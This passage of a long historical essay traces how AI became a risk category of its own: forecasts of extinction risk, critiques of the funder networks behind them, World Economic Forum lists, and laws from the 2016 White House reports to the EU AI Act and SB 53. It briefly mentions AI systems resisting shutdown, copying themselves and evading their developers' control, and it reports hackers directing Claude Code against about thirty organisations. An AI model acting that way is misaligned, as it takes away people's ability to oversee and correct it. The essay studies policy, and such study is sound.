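The wording of a question can greatly change estimates of extinction risk. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, and gave different examples, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. Wording probably affects experts less, but nobody had tested how much less. A median also doesn't show how widely estimates vary. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo 2024) found that 7 of 163 tournament forecasters had put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly zero.

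Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument, with prizes for persuasion, hardly moved either camp. Accuracy on short-range questions has not settled who is right so far, either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-run risk.

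The mistake about progress still matters for the superforecasters' low figure. Among those who answered a follow-up survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. The 1% figure is probably the better starting point for anyone who now thinks such AI is likely well before 2070, though it is still well below Ord's estimate.

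As in 2008, AI's place on the list depends on how bad a disaster has to be to count. The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity, about twice the chance they gave AI, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

Recent lists also differ on what the risk from AI is. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) has five entries, and its entry for AI is about military decision-making. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 24 risks, all from AI, ranked by 272 experts. Even assuming pragmatic precautions, the experts gave five of these risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, including cyberattacks and weapons, unemployment and inequality, and the concentration of power. The threshold for a catastrophe was much lower than Ord's, since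 a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy would each have counted (University of Queensland, 2026).

### The influence of a small network

Critics argue that a small group with rich donors pushed AI up these lists. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), the existential-risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that a "techno-utopian" school of thought dominated their field and did not represent humanity's views. They also said that senior colleagues had tried to stop them from publishing, mostly for fear of losing donors. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres have traced both the fear of superintelligence and the race to build it to the same futurist movements.

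The network was small. Bostrom co-wrote the 2008 survey, co-edited the book and advised CSER, and the book's acknowledgements name Ord, Tegmark and Joy. Tallinn gave money to the Singularity Institute and helped found two of the other organisations. When it made its grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers and was engaged to the sister of one of them.

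Estimates circulated within this network as well. The World Economic Forum's 2015 report supported its passage on AI by quoting the computer scientist Stuart Russell and citing a survey of the most-cited AI scientists, apparently the one by Müller and Bostrom. CSER then noted that the Forum was reinforcing the message of CSER's own advisers, Bostrom and Russell. Much of what looked like outside confirmation therefore came from the same people. The 2022 tournament gave participants a list of earlier estimates of AI risk, several of which were 5%. About 42% of its experts, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement closely tied to these donors. Funders also affected which risks the main tournament covered. Hadshar reports that the organisers left out engineered germs because funders worried about spreading dangerous information, and asked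 about them in a separate survey afterwards.

Defenders of the research reply that its arguments should be judged on their merits, because who funded a paper has no bearing on whether a highly capable machine with the wrong goal would be dangerous. Karnofsky's change of mind is some evidence that the arguments could persuade a sceptic, though he moved in the same circles as the people who made them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned. Defenders can take this to mean that the sceptics haven't read the arguments, but the finding fits the critics' account about as well, since people who find the arguments silly have little reason to read more of them.

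The reply works better for the arguments than for the numbers. Readers can look for a flaw in the claim that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to resist being switched off, but they can't check Ord's estimate of one in ten in the same way. It is a judgement, so it matters who was asked and what they had been reading. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) shows the same difficulty with engineered germs, where Ord's estimate is one in thirty and two other researchers called extinction extremely unlikely.

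The superforecasters are the best available test of the network's influence, since few of them had ties to effective altruism. They put the risk of extinction from AI at about a twenty-sixth of Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from AI, but ranked AI above nuclear war and engineered germs as a cause of extinction. They also gave AI the largest share when asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on reducing such risks. This suggests that the network affected people's estimates of the risk's size more than whether they ranked AI first, although the superforecasters had also seen the network's estimates.

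The treatment of nanotechnology also weakens the critics' case. Bostrom and his colleagues ranked it first in 2002 and joint first in 2008, and several of them had friends who worked on it, but they let it drop when the technology failed to advance. People who only wanted to promote their favourite dangers would have had less reason to do that.

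## AI as a category of its own in policy and law, 2014–2026

Bostrom and his colleagues had ranked AI as a danger in its own right since 2002, but governments and large companies took much longer to do so. The World Economic Forum, which hosts political and business leaders in Davos each January, has published a list of global risks every year since 2006, and these lists provide a fairly continuous record of the change.

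### The World Economic Forum's list

Nanotechnology was on the World Economic Forum's first list of risks. Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology risks assessed by the World Economic Forum* (2008) reports that the Forum wrote four nanotechnology scenarios. In the worst scenario for 2015, companies had widely adopted nanoparticles before researchers proved that the particles harmed health. In the 2008 edition, the Forum still called nanotechnology a core risk because of the particles in paint, cosmetics and medical products, but rated it well below most other risks for both likelihood and severity.

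In January 2011 the World Economic Forum dropped "nanoparticle toxicity" from its Global Risks Report and introduced "threats from new technologies". The risk researcher Andrew Maynard (2011) called the new category far more generic in *Nanoparticle Toxicity dropped from the World Economic Forum Global Risks Report*. In *Addressing global risks requires more sophisticated thinking on new technologies*, Maynard and Harper (2011) gave nanotechnology and synthetic biology as examples of technologies it covered, and did not mention AI. The Forum was grouping technologies together in the same year that the European Commission settled on a separate definition of nanomaterials.

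The grouped risks were soon separated. By 2013 the list had grown to 50 risks, with individual entries for the unforeseen consequences of nanotechnology, of new life sciences and of attempts to counter climate change, but none for AI. The nanotechnology entry was still about toxic materials, and respondents who considered themselves experts on technology worried about it less than other respondents did.

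The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2014* cut its list of global risks to 31. Only three were technological, all of them digital: the breakdown of information networks, large cyberattacks, and data theft. Nanotechnology has not had an entry since. Its removal is weak evidence that people had stopped worrying about it, because the Forum was revising the list to fit a new definition of global risk.

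AI entered the World Economic Forum's list of global risks in *Global Risks 2015*, which added "massive and widespread misuse of technologies" and gave 3D printing, AI, geo-engineering and synthetic biology as examples. Misuse was a good description of the danger from synthetic biology. The Forum pointed out that such work does not require large facilities or easily tracked materials, and imagined a single rogue individual designing a virus as deadly as Ebola and as contagious as flu. This is very close to Joy's argument of 2000.

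In the same edition, the Forum relied on Stuart Russell for its account of the core problem with AI. He worried about machines whose goals differ subtly from what their inventors intended. Such machines could do harm without anyone misusing them, so "misuse" described the problem poorly. The Forum had put AI and synthetic biology in one entry while explaining, a few pages apart, that they were dangerous for different reasons. It did see a similarity between them. In a passage that CSER quoted, it wrote that nobody could fully assess the risks of either field in the laboratory and that some might be existential.

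By then people mentioned nanotechnology mostly as a source of lessons for governing other technologies. IEET's *World Economic Forum highlights risks of emerging technologies* observed that insights from governing nanotechnology were being applied to synthetic biology, geoengineering, AI and robotics.

For 2017 the World Economic Forum added questions about twelve emerging technologies, from blockchain to space technology, to its survey, which almost 750 people completed. One item combined nanomaterials with other advanced materials. *The Global Risks Report 2017* (2017) found that more than 40% of respondents put AI and robotics among the three technologies most in need of better governance, and biotechnology also passed 40%. But AI and robotics was the technology that respondents most often expected to make other global risks worse, and the report gave AI its own chapter.

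The Forum contrasted biotechnology, which tended to be heavily regulated and had been the subject of an international convention since 1992, with AI, which was only lightly governed in most countries. This was because AI was a general-purpose technology, with uses in many fields that already had their own rules. For example, data law covered online translation services, and international engineering standards covered industrial robots. This could equally be a reason to pass a law on AI or to leave AI to the existing regulators and give them more technical staff. The US government had roughly chosen the second option a few months earlier.

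The World Economic Forum gave AI its own entry in the 2024 edition of its Global Risks Report. It explained in an appendix that it had "split out" AI from the frontier technologies, and defined the new risk as the intended or unintended negative consequences of advances in AI. It also made several other changes to the list, such as separating extreme weather from earthquakes and volcanoes. The 1,490 people surveyed in September and October 2023 ranked AI sixth among risks over the next ten years, but outside the top ten over the next two.

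Survey respondents did not seem to think that AI needed very different treatment from the frontier technologies it had been separated from. When asked which approaches had the most potential to reduce each risk, 54% chose national and local regulation for AI and 53% chose it for frontier technologies. Research and development was chosen by 51% for AI and 58% for frontier technologies.

AI has since come to rank far above other frontier technologies as a ten-year risk. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, based on more than 1,300 responses, ranks AI 30th over two years and 5th over ten, the largest rise of any risk between the two periods. It ranks the remaining frontier technologies 33rd over two years and 25th over ten.

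### What the rankings measure

At first the Forum tried to estimate deaths and financial losses. It stopped because nobody could put a sensible figure on risks such as biodiversity loss, and since 2009 it has surveyed people from its own network in business, government, universities and other organisations. For the 2014 edition, respondents scored each risk from 1 to 7 for likelihood and for impact, and the Forum averaged the scores. Respondents to the 2024 survey instead rated how severe each risk was likely to be over two and ten years. The two surveys also had different respondents and lists of risks, so their ranks are not directly comparable.

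A risk's rank also does not show how severe people think it is. If twenty risks have average scores within a few tenths of a point of each other, a small change in opinion can move one of them ten places. AI can also rise in the ranking because respondents have become less worried about other risks.

The entries also overlap. In 2026, misinformation ranked second over two years and cyber insecurity sixth, and AI contributes to both. In the 2024 edition, 53% of respondents picked "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation" as one of the risks most likely to cause a global crisis that year. AI's low two-year rank therefore understates how worried people are about what it might do soon. The AI entry also covers any harm to individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies, so one respondent might be scoring lost jobs and another human extinction.

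The World Economic Forum warned in 2014 that people tend to worry more about current headlines and recent events. Respondents to its survey gain nothing by being accurate, and a high rank does not show that AI became more dangerous from one year to the next. The Forum's decisions about what to list are more useful than the votes for dating the change in how people classified AI.

### The White House reports of 2016

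In October 2016, President Obama's National Science and Technology Council, which also coordinated the nanotechnology programme, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* and a research plan. A White House report on AI and jobs followed in December. The three documents treated AI as a single subject because one set of methods, machine learning, was spreading through medicine, transport, policing and finance, and because the government was already spending about $1.1 billion a year on unclassified AI research.

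The council, however, recommended that agencies adapt their existing rules instead of having a single regulator for AI. The transport department would deal with self-driving cars and the aviation authority with drones. The council also considered superhuman AI, as Congress had told the nanotechnology programme to do thirteen years earlier, and concluded that long-term concerns about it "should have little impact on current policy".

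### Ethics guidelines and the OECD principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI at Asilomar. The choice of venue was an obvious reference to the biologists' meeting there in 1975. Participants endorsed 23 principles. Unlike the biologists' safeguards, these were very broad and nobody had the job of enforcing them. One, for example, was that AI should benefit as many people as possible.

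By 2019 the ethicists Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena had found 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, most published since 2016. Transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy came up most often, but no principle appeared in all 84, and the same words meant different things in different documents.

These guidelines treated AI as one subject because people in different situations had similar complaints. A program trained on past data might reject a loan, recommend a prison sentence or discard a job application, and the person affected might be unable to find out why. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls compared six prominent sets of principles and found that nearly everything in them fitted the four traditional principles of medical ethics. They needed to add only one for AI, "explicability", meaning that people should be able to understand how a system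 works and who is responsible for it.

The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019. Its 36 members and six other countries endorsed them, and the G20 soon drew on them for its own. The OECD's most lasting contribution was probably its definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. With this definition, officials could ask who was responsible for a particular system during its design, testing and use. The label "converging technologies", which the OECD had criticised a few years earlier, had never given them anything so definite to examine. The principles are not binding, but the European Union later put a very similar definition into law.

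### The US initiative of 2021

Congress passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act as part of a defence bill, overriding President Trump's veto on 1 January 2021. The Act resembles the nanotechnology law of 2003, with a coordinated research programme, a national office, an outside advisory committee, a network of research institutes and some money for work on ethics. Congress wanted the United States to stay ahead in AI and its agencies to work together, so the Act grouped AI work mostly by office and budget, as the nanotechnology programme had done in its field.

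The act has no equivalent of Brad Sherman's clause on superhuman AI. Its main contribution to managing risk was to instruct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to write a voluntary framework for organisations to identify, measure and manage the risks of their AI systems. The institute published the framework in January 2023.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the first broad law on AI in April 2021. The proposal followed European product safety law, which requires manufacturers to show that a product such as a machine or toy is safe before selling it. It covered AI systems in general, but a company's obligations depended on how the system was used. It banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It allowed others, such as choosing between job applicants, under strict conditions, and left most AI systems alone. The Commission argued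 for a single law because AI systems shared features, including opacity and dependence on data, that made existing rights hard to enforce.

General-purpose models did not fit this scheme, because the same model can write a poem, sort job applications or explain a chemical reaction. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, legislators added separate duties for the developers of such models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach that threshold in about twelve days.

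This threshold is easy to check and applies before anyone knows what a model can do, which is useful if one accepts Collingridge's dilemma. But much like the European definition of nanomaterials, it relies on size, which is only a rough guide to danger, and better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computing. The Commission can therefore add smaller models to the group and remove larger ones.

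The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the act's rules on high-risk uses. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models in August 2026.

### Bletchley and the United Nations

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the summit's declaration along with the EU. The summit was mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories worried about deliberate misuse and about losing control of systems that do not follow human intentions, especially in cybersecurity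 and biotechnology.

This category was narrower than the OECD's or the EU's. The OECD's definition of an AI system includes spam filters, but the Bletchley summit concentrated on frontier models because their abilities were growing quickly and even their developers could not fully predict them. The small number of companies making such models also helped, since most of them could attend. Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test the models. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Campaigners for workers and civil rights complained that Bletchley had given too little attention to harms that AI was already causing.

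Some governments also wanted a scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The World Economic Forum mentioned the idea in its 2024 report and thought such a body would have to represent countries fairly and keep up with a fast-moving science, which are hard to do together. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over American opposition. The panel was organized around AI because governments, including those of countries with no leading AI companies, wanted a common account of the evidence.

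The panel summarises research and is not allowed to tell governments what to do. Its mandate also excludes military AI, although Nordmann's group had considered autonomous weapons one of the most serious dangers of AI as early as 2004.

### Other technologies inside AI rules

AI was one item in a 2003 law about nanotechnology, but by 2023 it had its own rules, which covered biology, chemistry and computer security.

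President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI was an early official example of biosecurity measures being included in AI policy. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also told officials to write rules requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened their orders. Biosecurity officials had already issued guidance on such screening in 2010, independently of AI policy. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025. That May, he called for new screening rules in an order about biological research, which returned the subject to biosecurity policy.

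AI companies had also begun to write similar lists. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and committed to stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. The policy covered models that could help make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and models that could act autonomously. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December and also covered cybersecurity and persuasion. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, autonomy and the use of AI to speed up AI research.

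In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, that explains how developers of general-purpose AI can comply with the AI Act. Most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory with a sufficiently advanced model must assess.

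Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The law covers catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

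| Document | Biological and chemical harm | Computer security | Machines beyond human control | Other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nanotechnology law, 2003 | No weapons listed; "environmental" concerns | Encryption | Self-replicating nanoscale machines; AI "which exceeds human capacity" | Enhanced human intelligence; defensive technologies |
| OpenAI framework, April 2025 version | Help in creating biological or chemical threats | Help with, or automation of, serious cyberattacks | AI that speeds up its own improvement | Nuclear and radiological threats, for further research |
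| EU code of practice, July 2025 | CBRN attacks or accidents | Large, sophisticated cyberattacks | People losing the ability to direct or shut down a model | Harmful manipulation of people |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon | Cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight | A model evading its developer's or user's control | Conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it |

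The three AI documents resemble each other partly because they share an origin. SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish and follow the kind of framework that several of them had already written. But some differences in the details could matter. The European code covers a model's help in planning a cyberattack that a criminal then carries out personally, while SB 53's cyberattack item covers only attacks in which the model acts without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI removed persuasion from its main categories in 2025, a few months before the European code included manipulation in its own. OpenAI also set its threshold for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the threshold in SB 53.

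The 2003 nanotechnology law and the AI rules both include other technologies because one technology might make another easier to develop. But the nanotechnology law did not specify what evidence would show this. Developers can test whether AI would help someone build a biological weapon by giving one group a model and another group only ordinary tools, then comparing how far each gets with a harmless task that resembles part of making a weapon.

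Such tests address a risk close to Joy's "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". OpenAI's 2025 framework tests whether a model gives a person with basic technical training meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. SB 53 similarly excludes information that is already public in much the same form. Both count only what the model adds, which is sensible because people can already learn chemistry from a library. The tests are still imperfect because growing a dangerous virus takes practical skill as well as instructions, and a harmless substitute task may not show whether a novice could do the real one.

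Self-replication has also returned as a concern. The preamble to the EU AI Act mentions the risk of models making copies of themselves, and OpenAI's 2025 framework lists "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a subject for research. Both refer to software, which is easy to copy, unlike a molecular assembler, which is hard to build. The uncertainty is over whether a model could obtain enough computing power to run its copies and avoid being shut down. The AI Act's preamble also mentions that machine-brain interfaces, such as brain implants, could make manipulation by AI more effective. None of the three newer lists in the table includes nanotechnology.

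AI rules cover the risks of other technologies only where an AI model is involved. The EU code and SB 53 do not apply to someone who grows a pathogen without using a model, but the ordinary laws on germs, chemicals and computer crime still do. The AI rules depend on specialists in biology and security to identify which kinds of help from a model would be dangerous, and those fields still need their own rules for people who do not use AI.

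### The position in December 2026

The United States still has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI, and the states have passed most of the binding legislation. New York's governor signed a law similar to California's in December 2025. "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) describes three federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

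The proposals differ mostly in how much they would require. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model, roughly as drug companies do before selling a medicine. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

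All three go much further than the 2003 law. They also treat frontier AI as sufficient reason for a regulator, without grouping it with other emerging technologies. Transformer reported in early December that none had become law. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

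## Competing explanations of AI's separation

AI now differs in two ways from the other technologies in the old grouping. It has its own rules and institutions, and it gets far more attention. An explanation of one difference may not explain the other. Geoengineering, for example, also has its own rules, but few governments have a national strategy for it.

Five explanations come up repeatedly. Several could be true at once, but they imply different things about when AI should have become separate and what should have happened to other technologies.

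| Explanation | When AI should have become separate | What should have happened to other technologies |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached wide use and molecular manufacturing did not | Soon after it began to affect large numbers of people | Technologies in wide use get their own rules, and unbuilt ones do not |
| An AI system might pursue aims its makers did not intend | Once people understood the argument, even if nobody could build such a system | Technologies without this hazard stay grouped |
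| AI is general-purpose and affects every sector | As it spread from one sector to the next | Other general-purpose technologies get similar treatment |
| Organised advocates and funders promoted it | After the organisations and the money appeared | Other technologies with determined advocates also become separate |
| States came to see it as a strategic contest | After governments adopted national strategies, mostly from 2017 | Other contested technologies become about as prominent |

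### When attention rose

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) covers the longest period of any count of news coverage. Fast and Horvitz searched more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016, found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots, and paid three people to label each one. Coverage of AI was lowest in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009.

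Coverage of AI began to rise in 2009, before any of the events that people usually credit for the increase. The best-known early success of deep learning came in 2012, when a neural network from the University of Toronto had an error rate of about 15% in an image-recognition contest, against 26% for the runner-up. Fast and Horvitz do not know what caused the rise, but they mention earlier progress with neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, where AI researchers had discussed the long-term effects of their work.

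Fast and Horvitz found that the share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI was more than three times as large in recent years as in the 1980s. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because there were only 231 such mentions in thirty years, and one worker's label was enough for a mention to count. When Fast and Horvitz checked labels for military uses of AI, about a fifth of those with at least one vote were wrong. Coverage also stayed two to three times more optimistic than pessimistic. In their sample of keywords associated with AI articles, "nanotechnology" appears only for 2000–2004 and "doomsday" only for 2010–2015, which is consistent with the dates of the grouping.

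According to earlier research reviewed in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), AI became ubiquitous in the news in the mid-2010s, and the tone grew more critical. Coverage jumped again after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that Swedish articles about short-term risks then increased the most and articles about long-term risks rose more modestly, though most articles made no argument about risk.

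Legislation came later than news coverage. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found no AI laws in the G20 countries in 2016, the year Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. American states passed fewer than 10 AI laws in 2020 and 150 in 2025. The number of witnesses on AI at congressional hearings rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025. The state count includes only laws that contain the words "artificial intelligence", so some of the increase may come from legislators using the term for software they would once have called something else.

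These dates best fit the explanation that AI became a separate category because it came into wide use, at least for law and for the jump in coverage after 2022. They do not fit that explanation for the concern about superhuman AI, which began long before anyone was using anything like it.

### Harm from AI in use and fear of losing control

As organisations adopted AI, concern developed about the ethics of its use. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labelled black people as higher-risk almost twice as often as white people. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formal beginnings of both AI ethics and AI safety to the mid-2010s. The two main conferences on AI ethics first met in 2018. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists the AI Now Institute,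 a New York research centre on AI's social effects, under November 2017.

The fear of losing control of machines is decades older than the research field devoted to it. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts that Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that more capable machines would bring the catastrophe of machine dominance nearer. If people had already described AI's distinctive hazard by 1960, the hazard alone cannot explain why the field formed half a century later.

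The hazard explains what the field studies. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) distinguishes AI safety by its focus on a scenario in which an arbitrarily capable agent is beyond its designer's control. Toxicologists and data protection lawyers had no tools for studying this, so researchers had to develop new ones. An influential 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned the concern into technical questions, such as how to stop a system from exploiting a flaw in the way its success is measured. Even so, the field had no independent conference as of 2021.

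AI safety and AI ethics still have largely separate research communities. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to identify 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics. Only 9.5% of these contained both safety and ethics keywords. Of the co-author collaborations, 83% stayed within one community, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two.

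The 83% figure probably overstates the divide. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51% had written a paper that matched both lists or had papers on each side. An author can also work on the same topic as people in the other camp without writing a paper with them.

Public arguments have been sharper. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) cites a 2023 interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google to speak about the danger of extinction. Hinton said that his concerns differed from those of Timnit Gebru, known for her work on bias, and that hers were not "existentially serious". The funders also differed, with the Ford and MacArthur foundations supporting Gebru's research institute and Open Philanthropy being the largest funder of work on losing control of AI.

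In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. The hackers chose the targets, and the AI carried out most of the operation.

This is good evidence that a capable system can do serious harm its makers did not intend. It is weaker evidence for the older fear of a machine with its own aims, because the AI was carrying out tasks people had given it. It also came far too late to explain why AI became a separate category. So did the rise in the broader count that AI News reports from Stanford's index, from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025. By then, more people were using AI and more were looking for incidents to report.

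### Other technologies with rules of their own

Four other technologies also acquired rules or debates of their own, mostly before many people were using them.

Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, is the clearest case of a technology that got its own conference and the attention of treaty bodies while nobody was using it to cool the planet on any meaningful scale. In March 2010 scientists held a conference on it at Asilomar, seven years before the conference there that produced the 23 AI principles. That October the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to hold off on geoengineering that might affect biodiversity, apart from small studies. In 2013 the parties to a treaty on marine dumping adopted an amendment on fertilising the ocean, but more than a decade later too few had ratified it for it to take effect.

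Quantum computing got its own US law, the National Quantum Initiative Act, in December 2018, two years before the equivalent law for AI. Its main danger was a specific one, that a large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects online data. The US standards agency published replacement methods in August 2024, before anyone had built such a machine.

The OECD issued a recommendation on neurotechnology (devices that read or alter brain activity) in 2019, and Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity. UNESCO adopted international standards on neurotechnology on 5 November 2025, four years after adopting its recommendation on AI ethics. According to Stanford HAI, the neurotechnology standards cover "neural data" rights and mental privacy.

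Synthetic biology has inherited many of biosecurity's practices, such as screening DNA orders, but it has also raised new debates. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against making "mirror" bacteria, built from reversed versions of the molecules of life, because immune systems might fail to recognise them. They thought such bacteria were at least a decade away.

Wide use was therefore not necessary for a technology to become a separate category. In all four cases, somebody could name a particular harm, and most experts agreed that the technology was physically possible. Molecular manufacturing had a famous harm, grey goo, but never had that agreement. However, these four were chosen because they have rules or debates, and technologies that never acquired any are easier to overlook, which weakens the comparison.

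It still suggests that AI's separation was fairly ordinary. Each field in the old grouping had its own hazards. AI would probably have become a separate category even if it had stayed as obscure as geoengineering, but its prominence is harder to explain.

### Whether general-purpose technologies get special treatment

A general-purpose technology spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and leads to inventions in other fields, as steam power and electricity did. People often argue that AI needs its own policies because it is this kind of technology. RSIS's *AI and Technology Convergence* (2020), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, also compares AI to electricity, but it recommends that governments encourage convergence and treats rules for AI as groundwork for governing human augmentation later. AI's general-purpose nature can thus also be a reason to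 keep it grouped with other emerging technologies.

Nanotechnology is also an awkward test case. In *Nanotechnology and the Emergence of a General Purpose Technology*, Graham and Iacopetta (2008) used American patents to measure how widely later inventors drew on a technology. For each patent, they calculated the share of later citations that came from each patent class, then subtracted the sum of the squared shares from 1. The score is 0 if all the citations come from one class and 0.9 if they come equally from ten.

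Nanotechnology patents scored significantly higher than information technology patents. The National Nanotechnology Initiative publicised related research by the same group as evidence that nanotechnology might be a general-purpose technology. By this measure, nanotechnology should have become at least as prominent as computing.

The score measures how evenly citations are spread but doesn't count them, so Graham and Iacopetta also measured what share of new patents in each class cited the technology at all. Near the top of the ranking, the share was about 80% for information technology and 9% for nanotechnology. Inventors in many fields were using nanotechnology, but not very much. Nanotechnology was at an early stage, and the study did not consider AI separately, but it suggests that how heavily people use a technology matters more than how many fields use it. If so, generality is mostly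 part of the explanation from wide use. It helps explain why AI spread so far and why so many different regulators had to deal with it.

### What advocates and funders could do

People who feared superhuman AI had an organisation from 2000 but little money for about the next fifteen years. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) reports that Open Philanthropy directed more than $270 million to AI safety research between 2016 and 2023, or about $34 million a year. Private investors put more than 8,000 times that annual amount into American AI companies in 2025.

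A small sum could still have a large effect because hardly anyone else was paying for this work. A computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that researching AI safety would have meant losing other funding. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how the movement recruited through online forums and career advice, and developed its ideas through forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Its members took jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, so when ChatGPT alarmed governments, they could turn to people who already had a detailed account of what might go wrong.

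The money came too late to explain the rise in news coverage from 2009. It also does not explain the public reaction after 2022 well. In Sweden, the biggest increase was in articles about short-term risks, and participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction. Governments at Bletchley, by contrast, discussed loss of control at length. The advocates probably influenced officials more than the public, though officials were also hearing from Hinton and other scientists who did not need grant money.

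Differences between countries provide some further evidence. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, observe that experts and organisations in rich countries most often raise the fear of losing control of AI. Experts who come from or study poorer countries tend to put inequality and social or ecological disruption first. If concern depended only on the strength of the argument, it should vary less from place to place. But people everywhere also attend to the problems nearest to them, and most advanced AI companies are in rich countries.

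Molecular manufacturing shows the limits of advocacy. Drexler founded an institute in 1986, drew opposition from a Nobel laureate and got the attention of Congress, but neither he nor his supporters had a working system to demonstrate. AI's advocates were in much the same position until the 2010s.

### What rivalry between states explains

Governments noticed AlphaGo even though it had almost no users. In March 2016, two days after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol ended, South Korea announced about $860 million for AI research over five years. China published a plan in July 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. Stanford HAI now treats "AI sovereignty", a state's control over its own AI, as a central principle of national policy. The number of state-backed AI supercomputing clusters in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025.

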